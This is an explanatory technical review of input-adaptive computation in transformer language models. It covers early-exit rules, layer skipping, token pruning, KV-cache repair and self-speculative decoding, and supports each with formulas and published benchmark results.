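# Input-adaptive computation in transformers: early exit, layer skipping, token pruning and their reliability

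## What does it mean for a transformer to spend different amounts of computation on different inputs?

Input-adaptive computation lets a transformer, the neural network design behind nearly all current large language models, do more work for some inputs than for others. A standard transformer uses the same number of operations on every piece of text, whether the next word is obvious or hard to predict. Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2024) start from this observation in *Mixture-of-Depths* and argue that some pieces of text need fewer operations. Adaptive methods stop processing a piece of text early, skip some steps, or discard some of the text partway through.

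### How a transformer processes text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers often thousands long, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. All layers have the same design, but each has its own weights, the numbers learned during training. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 8 billion weights and 32 layers.

Each layer has an attention sublayer and a feed-forward sublayer, often called the MLP. The attention sublayer computes a query, a key and a value from every token's vector. It compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the results into proportions that sum to one, and averages the values in those proportions. Information moves between tokens only in this sublayer. The MLP then transforms each token's vector separately. It accounts for about two thirds of both the weights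 and the arithmetic, according to Patel and Singh (2026) in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*.

Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it. Patel, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *TokenGate*, write the step for token i as follows (leaving out a normalization before each sublayer):

a_i = h_i + Attention(h)_i

new h_i = a_i + MLP(a_i)

The running sum h is the residual stream, and adaptive methods depend on it. The vector keeps the same size at every depth, and each layer only refines it. *A-ViT* (Yin, Vahdat and colleagues, 2021) gives these two properties as the reason such a network can skip layers. If a layer does nothing, the next one still receives a vector it can process. The final step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next token, can also take a vector from any layer, though the resulting prediction may be poor.

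Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all prompt tokens in parallel. In decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. The system stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, one set per layer, in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the earlier text again at every step. A new token then needs only its own pass through the layers and a read of the cache. In Llama-3-8B, each token uses about 4 kilobytes of cache per layer. Patel and Singh put the full cache at 537 MB for 4,096 tokens, compared with 16 GB for the weights.

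### Arithmetic and memory

A processor has to fetch weights from memory and multiply with them, and the slower of these two jobs determines how long the computation takes. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates when the two take equal time. Multiplying B token vectors by a weight matrix with D rows and F columns takes 2BDF floating-point operations (FLOPs). Fetching the matrix at two bytes per weight moves 2DF bytes, so the processor does about B operations for each byte it fetches. Google's TPU v5e chip can do 197 trillion operations and read 820 billion bytes per second, a ratio of 240. Its speed is therefore limited by arithmetic when more than 240 tokens go through the matrix together, and by memory when fewer do.

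Prompts usually run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, so arithmetic normally limits the speed of prefill. Decoding processes only one token per request at each step, so it would take 240 simultaneous requests for arithmetic to become the limit. For LLaMA 2-13B on eight of these chips, with 26 GB of weights and a 6.7 GB cache, the chapter calculates a minimum of 4.98 milliseconds per generated token. Nearly all of that time is spent reading the weights and cache from memory, since the roughly 26 billion FLOPs of matrix multiplication for that token would take the same chips about 0.02 milliseconds.

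A larger batch, in which the hardware processes more requests together, spreads the time spent reading the weights over more requests. Attention does not benefit in the same way, because each request has its own KV cache.

*SPAD* (2025), a proposal for specialized chips, reports exceptions in both phases: prefill of very short prompts, such as 64 tokens, becomes sensitive to memory bandwidth, while decoding in large batches becomes sensitive to computing capacity. Which phase takes longer also depends on the workload. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) found that prefill took the larger share of the delay once inputs passed about 2,000 tokens. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) observes that models that write out long reasoning before they answer spend a greater share of the time on decoding.

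### The work as a grid of tokens and layers

We can draw a transformer's computation on an input as a grid with one column for each token and one row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell stands for one token passing through one layer. The full-depth model is the same model with every token passing through every layer, so it fills all the cells. It is the reference for both quality and amount of computation.

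Token pruning removes an input token at some layer, and later layers process the remaining tokens without it. Early exit also stops processing a token partway through the layers, but the model produces its output for that token from the last layer it reached. The exit rule, the test that permits an exit, usually compares a confidence score with a threshold.

Layer skipping removes single cells. The token bypasses one layer and continues with a later one, so its column can have gaps and still reach the top. A small learned component called a router often controls whether a layer is skipped. According to Raposo and colleagues, layer skipping may have an advantage over early exit because a token can skip the middle layers and later attend to tokens that went through all of them. Usage of the terms varies, and *River-LLM* (2026), for instance, counts layer skipping as a form of early exit.

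With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, a 32-layer model run at full depth fills 4,000 × 32 = 128,000 cells. If a pruning method runs all the tokens through the first 8 layers and keeps 1,000 of them for the remaining 24, the model fills 32,000 + 24,000 = 56,000 cells, or 44% of the full grid.

The cells do not all require the same amount of computation, because the number of token comparisons in attention grows with the square of the number of tokens. In this example, pruning reduces the comparisons to about 30% of the original count. It also shrinks the cache, since pruned tokens leave no keys or values in the later layers. At Llama-3-8B's 4 kilobytes per cell, the cache drops from about 524 MB to 229 MB.

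### Why fewer cells do not yet mean less time

Sometimes the cell count predicts time well. Xin, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *DeeBERT*, added early exits to BERT, a transformer that reads a text and classifies it. They defined the expected saving as

1 − (Σ i × N_i) / (Σ n × N_i)

where n is the number of layers and N_i the number of inputs that exit at layer i. This is the share of layer executions that the model avoids. It rose roughly in line with the measured saving in running time. But they fed in the texts one by one, and each text left the model as a whole.

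Skipping layers saves less when a model generates text for many users at once, because during decoding the hardware must fetch a layer's weights if even one request in the batch needs that layer. If eight requests each skipped a random quarter of the layers, independently of one another, all eight would skip a given layer only about once in 65,000 passes. Real skipping decisions are not independent, but the same constraint applies.

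Da, Ferhatosmanoglu and Kalyvianaki (2026) explain in *vSkipper* that when a token skips a layer, the system must still compute and store that token's keys and values there, because later tokens will need them for attention. Running the router also takes time. They measured FlexiDepth, a version of Llama-3-8B that skips 8 of its 32 layers on average, and found that it decoded 14.6 to 21.0% more slowly than the original model in a standard generation loop.

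Prefill is a better target because arithmetic limits its speed, and each removed cell reduces the arithmetic. But a faster prefill mainly shortens the time to first token, the delay before the answer begins. Decoding hardly changes in the pruning example because, for a single request, each step still reads 16 GB of weights, and the smaller cache cuts the total reading by less than 2%. The most complete measure is the total work for the prompt and the whole answer, including any change in the answer's length.

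### Fixed budgets and threshold rules

Adaptive methods also differ in what they let the input change. Under a fixed budget, the designer sets how many tokens or layers to keep, or what share of them, and the input affects only which ones. Under a threshold rule, processing continues until a score passes a limit, and the input affects the total as well. (The length of a text changes the cost of any transformer, so the comparison is between inputs of equal length.)

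The pruning example always kept 1,000 tokens, so every 4,000-token prompt would use 56,000 cells. If the model instead kept every token scoring above some limit, it might keep 400 tokens of one prompt and use 41,600 cells, but keep 3,000 tokens of another and use 104,000. The second prompt would take two and a half times the work of the first, and nobody would know this until the model had run the first 8 layers.

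Raposo and colleagues chose the fixed budget because it is predictable. In their Mixture-of-Depths models, a router scores all tokens at a layer, and only the k highest-scoring ones pass through it. The best variant in their tuning runs processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens at every other layer, so it computed about 56% of all token-layer pairs. Because k never changes, all matrix sizes are known in advance, which is when hardware runs most efficiently.

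This scheme is difficult to use in decoding because whether a token ranks among the top k depends on the scores of later tokens, which have not been generated yet. The model was therefore trained to predict from the current token alone whether it would make the top k, and it soon did so with 99% accuracy. During generation, the model keeps to its compute budget only to the extent that these predictions are correct.

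The argument for pruning tokens by threshold is that keeping a fixed number or proportion of them suits some inputs badly. In *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers*, Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021) argue that PoWER-BERT, an early pruning method, can remove too much from long texts and too little from short ones because it cuts all inputs in a dataset to the same length. A later method, SpAtten, keeps a number of tokens proportional to the input's length but ignores its content. Their method drops a token when the average attention it receives falls below a threshold learned for each layer. This also avoids the sorting required for top-k selection, which they found inefficient on ordinary hardware.

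Computation under a threshold rule still has an upper limit. At worst, no input exits early and no tokens are dropped, so the system runs the full-depth model plus the checks. Its running time is hard to plan for because the amount of computation varies below that limit.

### What falls outside the definition

Several other ways of making models more efficient do not depend on the input. Quantization stores each weight in fewer bits, sometimes three or four instead of sixteen, which makes every cell more efficient to the same degree. Layer pruning permanently deletes whole rows of the grid. Distillation trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. *What Layers When* (2025) presents a layer-skipping method called GateSkip. It treats quantization and layer pruning as separate axes of efficiency and shows that GateSkip works in combination with both.

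Some models offer several sizes in one but leave the operator to choose between them. *AdaPerceiver* (Jajal, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2025) calls these models elastic and reserves "dynamic" for networks that adapt to each input. Mixture-of-experts models are closer to input-adaptive computation because their routers send each token to a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks. But as Raposo and colleagues note, the amount of computation stays constant and only the choice of weights varies.

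Sending easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model adapts computation to the input, but it only selects which grid to use, and that grid is still computed in full. Adjusting the length of a model's written reasoning changes the number of tokens, and so the number of columns in the grid. The term "early exit" can be misleading here. *River-LLM* describes a method called DEER that applies the idea to reasoning, ending it once confidence is high enough, but every token DEER generates can still pass through all the layers.

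### A short history

The idea is older than the transformer's use in language models. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step, an extra output between 0 and 1 after each round of computation. The network moved on once these outputs added up to 0.99, and training added a penalty for every extra round. In a test of whether a list of up to 64 digits held an odd number of ones, ordinary networks were wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, while adaptive networks with a low penalty averaged under 5%. The results depended heavily on the size of the penalty, which the experimenter had to pick by hand. DeeBERT, FastBERT and RightTool, which *DE³-BERT* (2024) names as pioneers, later brought early exit to BERT, and PoWER-BERT began the work on token pruning. He, Keivanloo and colleagues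 (2021) combined the two methods in one model in *Magic pyramid*. A-ViT used Graves's mechanism to drop parts of images. DACT-BERT used it in 2022 to learn how many layers to run for each text, as *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* (2026) recounts. For models that generate text, Raposo and colleagues cite work on early exit by Elbayad and colleagues from 2019 and by Schuster and colleagues from 2022, and their own Mixture-of-Depths followed in 2024. The move from classifying to generating brought the problems of batches and missing cache entries. Bae (2025), in *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference via Early-Exiting Algorithms*, explains that choices made token by token to save computation can lower the throughput of a whole batch. Much of the recent work, including vSkipper, tries to resolve this conflict.

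## How does a model stop at an early layer?

Early exit needs a rule for when to stop, and it leaves gaps in the KV cache that later tokens run into.

### One decoding step

Suppose a 32-layer model has written part of an answer. To produce the next token, it passes the latest token's vector through layer 1, layer 2 and so on. After a layer with an exit, the system applies the output head, the component that normally follows the last layer. The head multiplies the vector by a matrix W with one row for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. If h_i is the vector after layer i, then

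p_i = softmax(W h_i)

If the confidence score c_i reaches the threshold λ, the system outputs the most probable token under p_i. Otherwise the vector continues to the next exit, up to the last layer if necessary.

*LayerSkip* (Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) applied the output head after every layer of Llama 1 7B while the model completed a short Python function. The predictions from the first layers were irrelevant to the text, and those from later layers converged on the final answer, though not always steadily. At one position the top prediction was "range" at layer 7, changed to something else between layers 22 and 26, and then returned to "range". The word "for" at the start of a loop, which looks easy to predict, needed all 32 layers. On average a token needed 23.45 layers, so even a perfect exit rule that needed no computation itself would have saved only about 26% of the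 computation. This result comes from a single prompt on a model not trained for early exit, but it explains why many methods also change the training.

### Four exit rules

A common rule uses the gap between the two most probable tokens:

c_i = p_i(first) − p_i(second)

One confidence score is the gap between the probabilities of the top two candidates. If these are 0.70 and 0.20, the score is 0.50. *Two-dimensional early exit optimisation of LLM inference* (Hůla, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap to classify the sentiment of reviews. The system reads a review sentence by sentence and uses more layers with each new sentence. It ignores small gaps, adds each of the others to the total for the class it favors, and stops when one total passes a limit. On the simpler tasks, it was 1.4 to 2.3 times faster, counted in operations, than the best possible exit by layer alone. DeeBERT instead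 used the entropy of the whole distribution, −Σ p log p, which is low when a few answers hold most of the probability.

Classification involves only a handful of classes, but a language model has to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Yoo, Malla and colleagues (2026) calculate in *ADEPT* that using an output head once in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, takes 161 million FLOPs per token, compared with 119 million for a whole layer.

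Comparing the vectors of successive layers is much cheaper:

c_i = (h_i · h_{i−1}) / (‖h_i‖ ‖h_{i−1}‖)

A model can stop when a token's vector barely changes from one layer to the next, as measured by the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. This rule assumes that a vector that has stopped changing will lead to the same prediction at the end, but the vector may settle only briefly. Yoo and colleagues therefore compare it with the sum of the token's normalized vectors from all earlier layers. In their tests on GPT-2 XL, this worked better than comparing it with the previous layer alone.

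A trained classifier can also compute the score from the vector:

c_i = σ(w · h_i + b)

The classifier's only parameters are w, which has one learned weight per entry of the vector, and b, a learned constant. The function σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. During training, the correct answer is 1 if the top prediction at layer i matches that of the last layer, and 0 otherwise.

The "patience" rule, which PABEE introduced for BERT, relies on agreement between successive exits. It keeps a count n_i:

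n_i = n_{i−1} + 1 if exits i and i−1 have the same top prediction, otherwise 0

PABEE stops the model when a set number of consecutive exits make the same prediction. One overconfident exit can't end the computation, but the system must run an output head at every exit it passes. Yoo and colleagues note that requiring identical predictions often hurts PABEE. Its successor, F-PABEE, instead measures how similar the exits' predicted distributions are.

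At best, these rules estimate whether the remaining layers would change the token, not whether the token is correct. Only the classifier is trained to predict directly whether the token would change.

### CALM and its falling threshold

*Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) compared the gap, similarity and classifier rules in a system called CALM. The system ran on T5, which reads the prompt with one stack of layers, the encoder, and writes the answer with another, the 8-layer decoder. Only the decoder could exit early. The researchers chose thresholds with a statistical test meant to limit how far the output differs from the full-depth model's.

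At a limit of 0.1 (on a scale from 0 to 1), the gap rule used an average of 5.73 decoder layers per token when summarizing news, for an estimated speedup of 1.41×. The classifier exited later, after 7.16 layers on average, but reached 1.42× because it takes very little compute to run. The similarity rule almost never exited early. Over a wider range of thresholds, its results were often worse than those from giving every token the same number of layers.

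The gap rule more than doubled the decoder's FLOPs in this test because it ran the output head at successive layers. It still saved time because the next layer can start while the head is computing. On translation, the rule used an average of 3.35 layers and doubled the speed. When the allowed quality loss was instead 0.05, measured against human-written summaries, the rule used an average of 1.73 layers on news summarization and ran 3.53 times as fast.

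CALM also lowers the threshold as the answer grows. The reason comes from an experiment in which Schuster and colleagues replaced a single token of the output with the model's tenth choice. The earlier the replacement, the more the rest of the text suffered, because more tokens depended on it. Replacing a token with the first layer's prediction did much less damage. For token t of an answer with a maximum length of N, the threshold is

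λ_t = 0.9λ + 0.1e^(−τt/N)

limited to the range from 0 to 1. The constant τ sets how fast it falls. With λ = 0.8 and τ = 4, the value CALM used for summaries and translation, the threshold starts at 0.82 and ends near 0.72. The decline depends only on a token's position, so a difficult word late in the answer also gets the easier test.

A falling threshold also gives finer control. With a constant threshold, saving more computation made the similarity to the full-depth output drop suddenly by more than 10 points. The falling threshold offered several settings between those two levels.

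### Training a model for exits

Ordinary training fits the output head only to vectors from the last layer. One way to exit earlier is to give every layer its own head, as Elbayad and colleagues did for translation. With a large vocabulary, these heads add many weights. Yoo and colleagues calculated that 47 extra heads for GPT-2 XL would have 3.8 billion weights, compared with about 1.6 billion in the model itself.

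CALM uses one head for all layers and trains the layers together. It computes the usual prediction error after each layer and adds up the errors, weighting each in proportion to the layer's depth. In an 8-layer decoder, the last layer's error gets 8/36 of the total weight and the first layer's gets 1/36.

LayerSkip also has a shared head, and it adds layer dropout, which means that training randomly leaves out layers so that the model relies less on the later ones. For layer l of L, counting from 0, the probability of leaving it out is

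p_l = p_max (2^(l/(L−1)) − 1)

The first layer always runs, and the last drops out with probability p_max. For Llama 2 7B, Elhoushi and colleagues set p_max to 0.1, so the middle layers dropped out about 4% of the time. When training a model from scratch, they also raised the probabilities over time.

The training loss also includes the prediction error at the exits, with more weight on later layers. Including every layer's error at every step slowed training and lowered the accuracy of the last layer. Training therefore rotated through the layers, and in Llama 2 7B each exit was included in one step out of eight.

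They trained that model on another 52 billion tokens and then made every token exit at layer 16 of 32. At this exit, perplexity on Wikipedia, which measures how badly a model predicts the text, fell from 1,900 to 8.12, compared with 4.3 for the full-depth model. Accuracy on open-ended factual questions rose from almost zero to only 4%, while the full-depth model reached 23%. Early exit lowers scores on multiple-choice tests much less. Even without the special training, Llama 2 13B dropped only from 55.2% to 49.2% on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, when it stopped halfway. Elhoushi and colleagues suggest this is because such a test requires only one token, chosen from a few options. In a longer answer, one wrong token can lead to more.

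The training can also damage the full-depth model. Llama 2 7B lost 2.9 points on MMLU. Llama 3 8B, whose early layers were much worse at predicting text before this training, lost 6 points on MMLU, from 66.5% to 60.5%, and fell from 54.2% to 45.0% on GSM8K's math word problems. Comparing early-exit results only with the retrained model at full depth would not reveal this loss.

### The missing keys and values

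Suppose a token exits after layer 8 of 32 and the next token continues to layer 20. Attention at layer 20 then lacks a key and a value for the exited token, because that token never got that far. Layer 9's key and value can still be computed, since they come from the vector after layer 8. *River-LLM* estimates that exits chosen token by token could make Llama 3.2 1B 3.3 times as fast on GSM8K, with a 6% drop in accuracy, if filling in the missing keys and values and deciding when to exit took no time.

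Masking hides a token that exited early from attention in the layers where its key-value entries are missing. This requires no extra computation, but later tokens lose part of their context. SkipDecode prevents these gaps by never letting a token use more layers than the one before it, even if the later token is harder.

When a token exits early, CALM uses the exit layer's vector as the input to all later layers and computes each layer's keys and values with that layer's own matrices. Since these computations all start from the same vector, they can run in parallel. To measure the harm from copying alone, Schuster and colleagues used a perfect exit rule, which stopped at the first layer whose prediction matched the final one. The model used an average of 1.53 of its 8 layers and scored 38.24 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with reference summaries, compared with 38.32 at full depth. When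 they copied the exit layer's keys and values instead of its vector, the score fell to 23.02, which suggests that each layer's attention needs keys and values computed with its own matrices.

In Bae's tests, again with perfect exits, copying became less accurate as models grew larger and outputs longer, and the exit vectors also resembled the final ones less. On summaries of dialogues, the small version of T5 lost 0.67 points and the large version lost 1.24. LongT5 lost 7.99 of its 37.62 points on summaries that combine several news articles.

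Recomputing the missing entries makes them exact. In Bae's version, called FREE, the system keeps the vectors of tokens that have exited. When a later token needs the deeper layers, the system runs it and the stored vectors through those layers together. For a single request, most of the time goes into reading weights, so a few extra tokens in the same pass add little delay. The system still does the arithmetic for the exited tokens, but later. The deep layers also produce a second prediction for each exited token, which FREE uses to adjust the exit threshold. FREE allows only one early exit point, partly because exiting at the lowest layers of a large model can produce abnormally long answers, which would cancel some of the saving.

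*River-LLM* compares the repairs on Llama 3.2 1B, with thresholds set so that all reached about the same accuracy on GSM8K. Masking had to exit at the deepest layers to reach that accuracy. Recomputation used fewer layers but lost much of the gain in filling the cache, because the test did not include the special scheduling that some systems use for it. SkipDecode's restriction gave lower delays than copying. The comparison was made at accuracies of about 15% and 25%, well below the full-depth model's 33%, so it is little help in choosing a repair when quality must stay near the original.

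The paper's own method adds a copy of each layer with weights stored in 4 bits, which needs no training. It uses the similarity between a layer's input and output vectors to decide when a token exits. The token then continues through the copies of the later layers, and each copy writes its keys and values into the cache of the layer it replaces. The copies run 2.4 times as fast as the originals, and the average cosine similarity between their cache entries and the original ones stays above 0.97. Because exited tokens still pass through a quantized version of every later layer, the method combines early exit with quantization.

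Running one request at a time, it was 1.53 to 2.16 times as fast as the full-depth model across four models of up to 8 billion weights and three math and coding tests. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.9 points. The results for Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K include two quantization methods, HQQ and AWQ:

| Version | Accuracy | Tokens per second |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full-depth model, 16-bit | 78.2% | 25.3 |
| River-LLM with HQQ copies | 74.4% | 45.0 |
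| All layers in 4-bit HQQ | 69.8% | 47.5 |
| River-LLM with AWQ copies | 77.3% | 46.9 |
| All layers in 4-bit AWQ | 76.2% | 48.1 |

With the HQQ copies, tokens left the original layers after three layers on average, so nearly all the speedup came from quantization. The adaptive part recovered 4.6 points of accuracy compared with quantizing everything. It recovered only 1.1 points with AWQ, which reduces accuracy less than HQQ does.

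### Exits in prefill

During prefill, the model needs a next-token prediction only from the last token of the prompt. It needs the other prompt tokens for their keys and values. *River-LLM* stops all prompt tokens at the same layer, which keeps the parallel computation simple, while ADEPT lets each prompt token exit separately.

When a token exits in ADEPT, a small network called the hidden state mapper predicts what its vector would have been after the last layer. The mapper takes the current vector, the one from the previous layer, and the running sum used by the exit rule. The system then feeds the predicted vector into the key and value matrices of all the skipped layers at once, without computing their queries, attention or MLPs. For each skipped layer, filling the cache this way takes 8.5% of a layer's computation in GPT-2 XL and 9.5% in Llama 7B.

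Running the mapper also takes computation. In GPT-2 XL it has 184 million weights, and at two FLOPs per weight, each use takes about as much arithmetic as three layers. Exiting just before the end would therefore save no computation.

ADEPT reduced the computation of GPT-2 XL by 20% on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text, and perplexity improved slightly, from 35.8 to 33.9. But the mapper had been trained on this kind of text and the original model had not. For a fairer comparison, Yoo and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data, which gave it a full-depth perplexity of 13.9. ADEPT could then save only 3% of the computation without raising perplexity, and a 20% saving raised it to 19.3. The language tests measured only prefill, so they don't show how well the method works over a long generated answer.

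### The ideal speedup for one request

Suppose a model has L layers and a single exit after layer E. A share p of the tokens exits there and the rest continue to the end. The average number of layers per token is

pE + (1 − p)L

If r = E/L is the depth of the exit as a fraction of the whole model, this equals L(1 − p(1 − r)). The full-depth model runs L layers for every token, so the speedup is

L / (L(1 − p(1 − r))) = 1 / (1 − p(1 − r))

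*Batched Early-Exit LLM Inference Done Right with DREX* (Liu, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula as the ideal speedup for a request that runs alone. If 90% of tokens exit after a quarter of the layers and the rest use every layer, p is 0.9 and r is 0.25. The average token then uses 32.5% of the layers, and the speedup is 1/0.325, or about 3.1.

The share of tokens that continue through the remaining layers soon limits the speedup. If only half the tokens exit early, the speedup stays below 2 even when they exit almost immediately. The formula assumes that all layers take the same time and that checking the exit rule and filling the cache take no time. It does not apply directly to batches.

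Liu and colleagues also measured the quality of real exits with a LayerSkip version of Llama 2 13B. Tokens could exit after layer 15 of 40 if they met the gap rule, with a threshold that let about half of them do so. On GSM8K, 50.7% of tokens exited, which gives a speedup of at most 1.46 times by the formula. Accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.6%, even though each request ran alone and no token had to exit without meeting the rule.

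### Checking early tokens with the later layers

Self-speculative decoding uses early exits to draft tokens and the later layers to check them. It is a form of speculative decoding, in which a small model usually writes the draft and a larger one checks it. In LayerSkip, both are parts of the same model. One round works as follows:

1. The model generates d draft tokens one after another, using only the first E layers for each.
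2. It runs the remaining L − E layers on all the drafted positions together. This gives the full-depth prediction at each position.
3. The system compares the drafts with these predictions in order and accepts them up to the first disagreement. There it inserts the full-depth token and discards all later drafts.
4. The next round starts from the corrected text. If every draft was right, the check also supplies one additional token.

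With greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the most probable token, the output matches that of the full-depth model. If the text so far is what the full-depth model would have written, the check has the correct context for the first draft token and computes the correct next token. If the draft token matches, the context for the second draft token is also correct, and the same argument applies. If it doesn't match, the system replaces it and discards everything that depended on it. Liu and colleagues note that rounding can change the choice when two tokens have almost equal scores.

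The missing-cache problem also disappears, because the keys and values from the first E layers are already in the cache and the check adds those of the later layers. LayerSkip also saves the query at the exit so the check can continue from there. On a CPU, reusing these results saved 6 to 20 milliseconds per token.

Elhoushi and colleagues tested this on news summaries with Llama 2 7B, drafting 12 tokens at a time from layer 8. Plain early exit at that layer produced 232 tokens per second, compared with 63 for the ordinary model, but the summaries were nearly useless. Their ROUGE-2 score, which counts word pairs shared with a reference summary, fell from 0.079 to 0.012. With checking, which accepted 68.9% of the drafted tokens, the score was 0.078 and generation was 1.86 times as fast as with the ordinary model.

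To estimate the cost of a round for a single request, we can count how often the hardware reads the weights. It reads the first E layers once for each draft and once more for the additional token, and the later layers only once. That equals 1 + dr full passes. If the check accepts a share a of the drafts, the round yields 1 + ad tokens, so the speedup is roughly

(1 + ad) / (1 + dr)

For a 24-layer Llama model that turns spoken-style requests into structured commands, with d = 8, this comes close to what Elhoushi and colleagues measured:

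| Exit layer | Accuracy without checking | Drafts accepted | Calculated speedup | Measured speedup |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 62.9% | 76.0% | 2.36× | 2.0× |
| 12 | 79.4% | 97.6% | 1.76× | 1.64× |
| 18 | 83.3% | 98.9% | 1.27× | 1.24× |

Accuracy with checking was 82.9% at all three exits. The earliest exit was the fastest, even though it produced the most errors, because its drafts took so little compute. But the same model without LayerSkip training reached 85.9%. Checking can't recover the three points lost in training because it reproduces the full-depth output of the retrained model.

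Draft & Verify, an earlier method, avoids retraining by drafting with some middle layers removed. It cannot reuse computation from drafting when it checks the draft, because the two steps do not run the same layers in the same order. With Llama 2 13B, LayerSkip achieved a larger speedup than Draft & Verify on one summarization test (1.81× vs. 1.56×) and a smaller one on another (1.34× vs. 1.48×).

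Self-speculative decoding saves time without reducing the arithmetic. In the summarization test with Llama 2 7B, a round processed about 13 positions through all the layers to produce about 9 tokens, or 1.4 times the arithmetic of ordinary decoding. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile for a single request, where memory limits the speed. In large batches, as Liu and colleagues point out, checking the drafts adds significant time. Plain early exit still saves work there, because the exited tokens skip most of the computation in the later layers, but errors from exiting early remain in the answer.

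## How does a model skip or repeat layers for individual tokens?

Like early exit, layer skipping leaves gaps in the KV cache. *SafeDepth* (2026) points out that skipping also gives the next layer a vector unlike those it received in training. The router also needs a training signal, which is hard to get because training adjusts weights in small steps, while the choice to run or skip a layer is all or nothing.

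### Mixture-of-Depths

Each routed layer in Mixture-of-Depths has a router that consists of a single list of learned weights, w. For token i, with vector x_i, it computes the score

r_i = w · x_i

The fixed budget lets the k tokens with the highest scores through the layer, and the others keep their vectors:

new x_i = x_i + r_i f_i(chosen tokens) if token i is among the top k

new x_i = x_i otherwise

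Here f is the attention and MLP sublayers together, computed over the chosen tokens only. If k is half the sequence length, the MLP does half its usual arithmetic and attention makes a quarter of its usual comparisons, regardless of the scores.

Multiplying f by r_i lets training improve the router. A higher score strengthens the layer's effect on a token, so training raises the score if that improves the prediction. Without this factor, a small change in w would usually leave the same tokens in the top k and the output unchanged, giving the router no training signal. Learning the scores matters, because models with random scores performed drastically worse than ordinary ones. Raposo and colleagues also found it crucial to alternate routed layers with ordinary ones. One of their models, with 220 million weights, slightly outperformed the best ordinary model trained with the same number of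 FLOPs, and its training steps ran more than 60% faster.

When a token skips a layer, no key or value is stored for it there. This shrinks the cache, but it also means that no later token can attend to the skipped token at that layer. A single score therefore has to reflect both whether the token's own vector needs the update and whether later tokens will need its information. Raposo and colleagues suggest routing queries separately from keys and values, so that later tokens could still attend to a token at a layer where it isn't updated.

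During generation, a token's rank can change as the model adds more tokens. Suppose a layer processes only the k highest-scoring tokens, k is 2, and four tokens have the scores 0.9, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.2. The first and third go through the layer, but the second was in the top two until the model added the third.

Raposo and colleagues tested two fixes. One adds a term to the training loss that pushes the scores of chosen tokens above a fixed cutoff and the scores of the others below it. The model can then compare each new token's score with the cutoff. This term changed the main language-modeling loss by about 0.2 to 0.3%. The other trains a small separate network to predict from the same vector whether the token would make the top k. Training this network doesn't alter the rest of the model, so the main loss stays the same. Both methods replace the fixed budget used in training with a threshold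 during generation, so a passage with unusually many high-scoring tokens gets more computation.

### Routers added to a trained model

Mixture-of-Depths learns its routing while the model trains from scratch. Luo, Wang and Yan (2025), in *Adaptive Layer-skipping in Pre-trained LLMs*, instead added routers to a finished model and left its original weights unchanged. Their method, FlexiDepth, gives each of the last 16 layers of Llama-3-8B a router and an adapter. The router is a small network that compresses the token's vector to a sixteenth of its size, expands it again and computes a score g between 0 and 1. If g exceeds a threshold, the token runs through the layer:

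a = x + Attention(x)

new x = a + g MLP(a)

Otherwise it takes the cheaper path:

new x = x + (1 − g) Adapter(x)

(Both paths leave out normalization here.) The adapter has the same design as the MLP but one-sixteenth of its inner width. It learns to make the vector resemble the next layer's usual input.

When a token skips a layer, the model still computes the token's key and value with that layer's matrices, so the cache stays at full size. The model leaves out only the token's query, its attention comparisons and the MLP.

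During training, FlexiDepth minimizes the usual prediction error plus a penalty on the layers used:

penalty = α × average over tokens of (Σ g)²

The penalty squares the sum of a token's layer scores, so each further layer adds more for a token that already uses many. If every score is 1, going from 4 layers to 5 adds 9 units, and going from 15 to 16 adds 31. According to Luo and colleagues, this stops training from settling on skipping every layer or none. Training took about seven hours on eight A100 GPUs.

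They then removed one part at a time, retrained, and measured how much of the original model's performance each version kept on average over six tests:

| Version | Share of original performance | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| FlexiDepth | 102.1% | 65.7% |
| No keys and values for skipped tokens | 84.3% | 36.6% |
| Router with a single linear step | 68.7% | 13.1% |
| No adapter | 28.1% | 0.4% |

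With the original weights frozen, mismatched vectors did far more damage than missing keys and values. The linear router, similar to the one in Mixture-of-Depths, assigned too few layers to tokens that needed calculation. The router may work better when the rest of the model is trained with it.

Averages over such different tests can hide losses. In another comparison, versions of FlexiDepth that skipped 8 layers kept an average of 100.7% of the original performance. But accuracy on MMLU fell from 67.3% to 61.6%, while the share of coding problems solved on HumanEval rose from 29.9% to 34.1%. Luo and colleagues trained several versions and chose, for each test, one that skipped 8 layers on it. A single version with α = 0.001 skipped 2.0 layers on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sentence endings, and 10.4 on GSM8K. The designer can make skipping more or less likely through α but can't set how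 many layers are skipped.

*SafeDepth* changes the order of training by first teaching each adapter to reproduce the full layer's output, so that the router later chooses between two working paths. It then refines the router with feedback on the safety of complete responses.

### Residual gates

*What Layers When* avoids the all-or-nothing choice during most of the learning. Its method, GateSkip, puts a gate on the output of each attention and MLP sublayer:

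new h = h + o × σ(W h + b)

Here o is the sublayer's output, W and b are learned, and σ maps each entry to the range from 0 to 1. The gate scales each entry of o separately. Training starts with b at 5, and since σ(5) is about 0.993, the model is almost unchanged at first. A penalty pushes the gates toward zero, while training to reduce prediction error keeps the useful ones open. All the model's weights train along with the gates.

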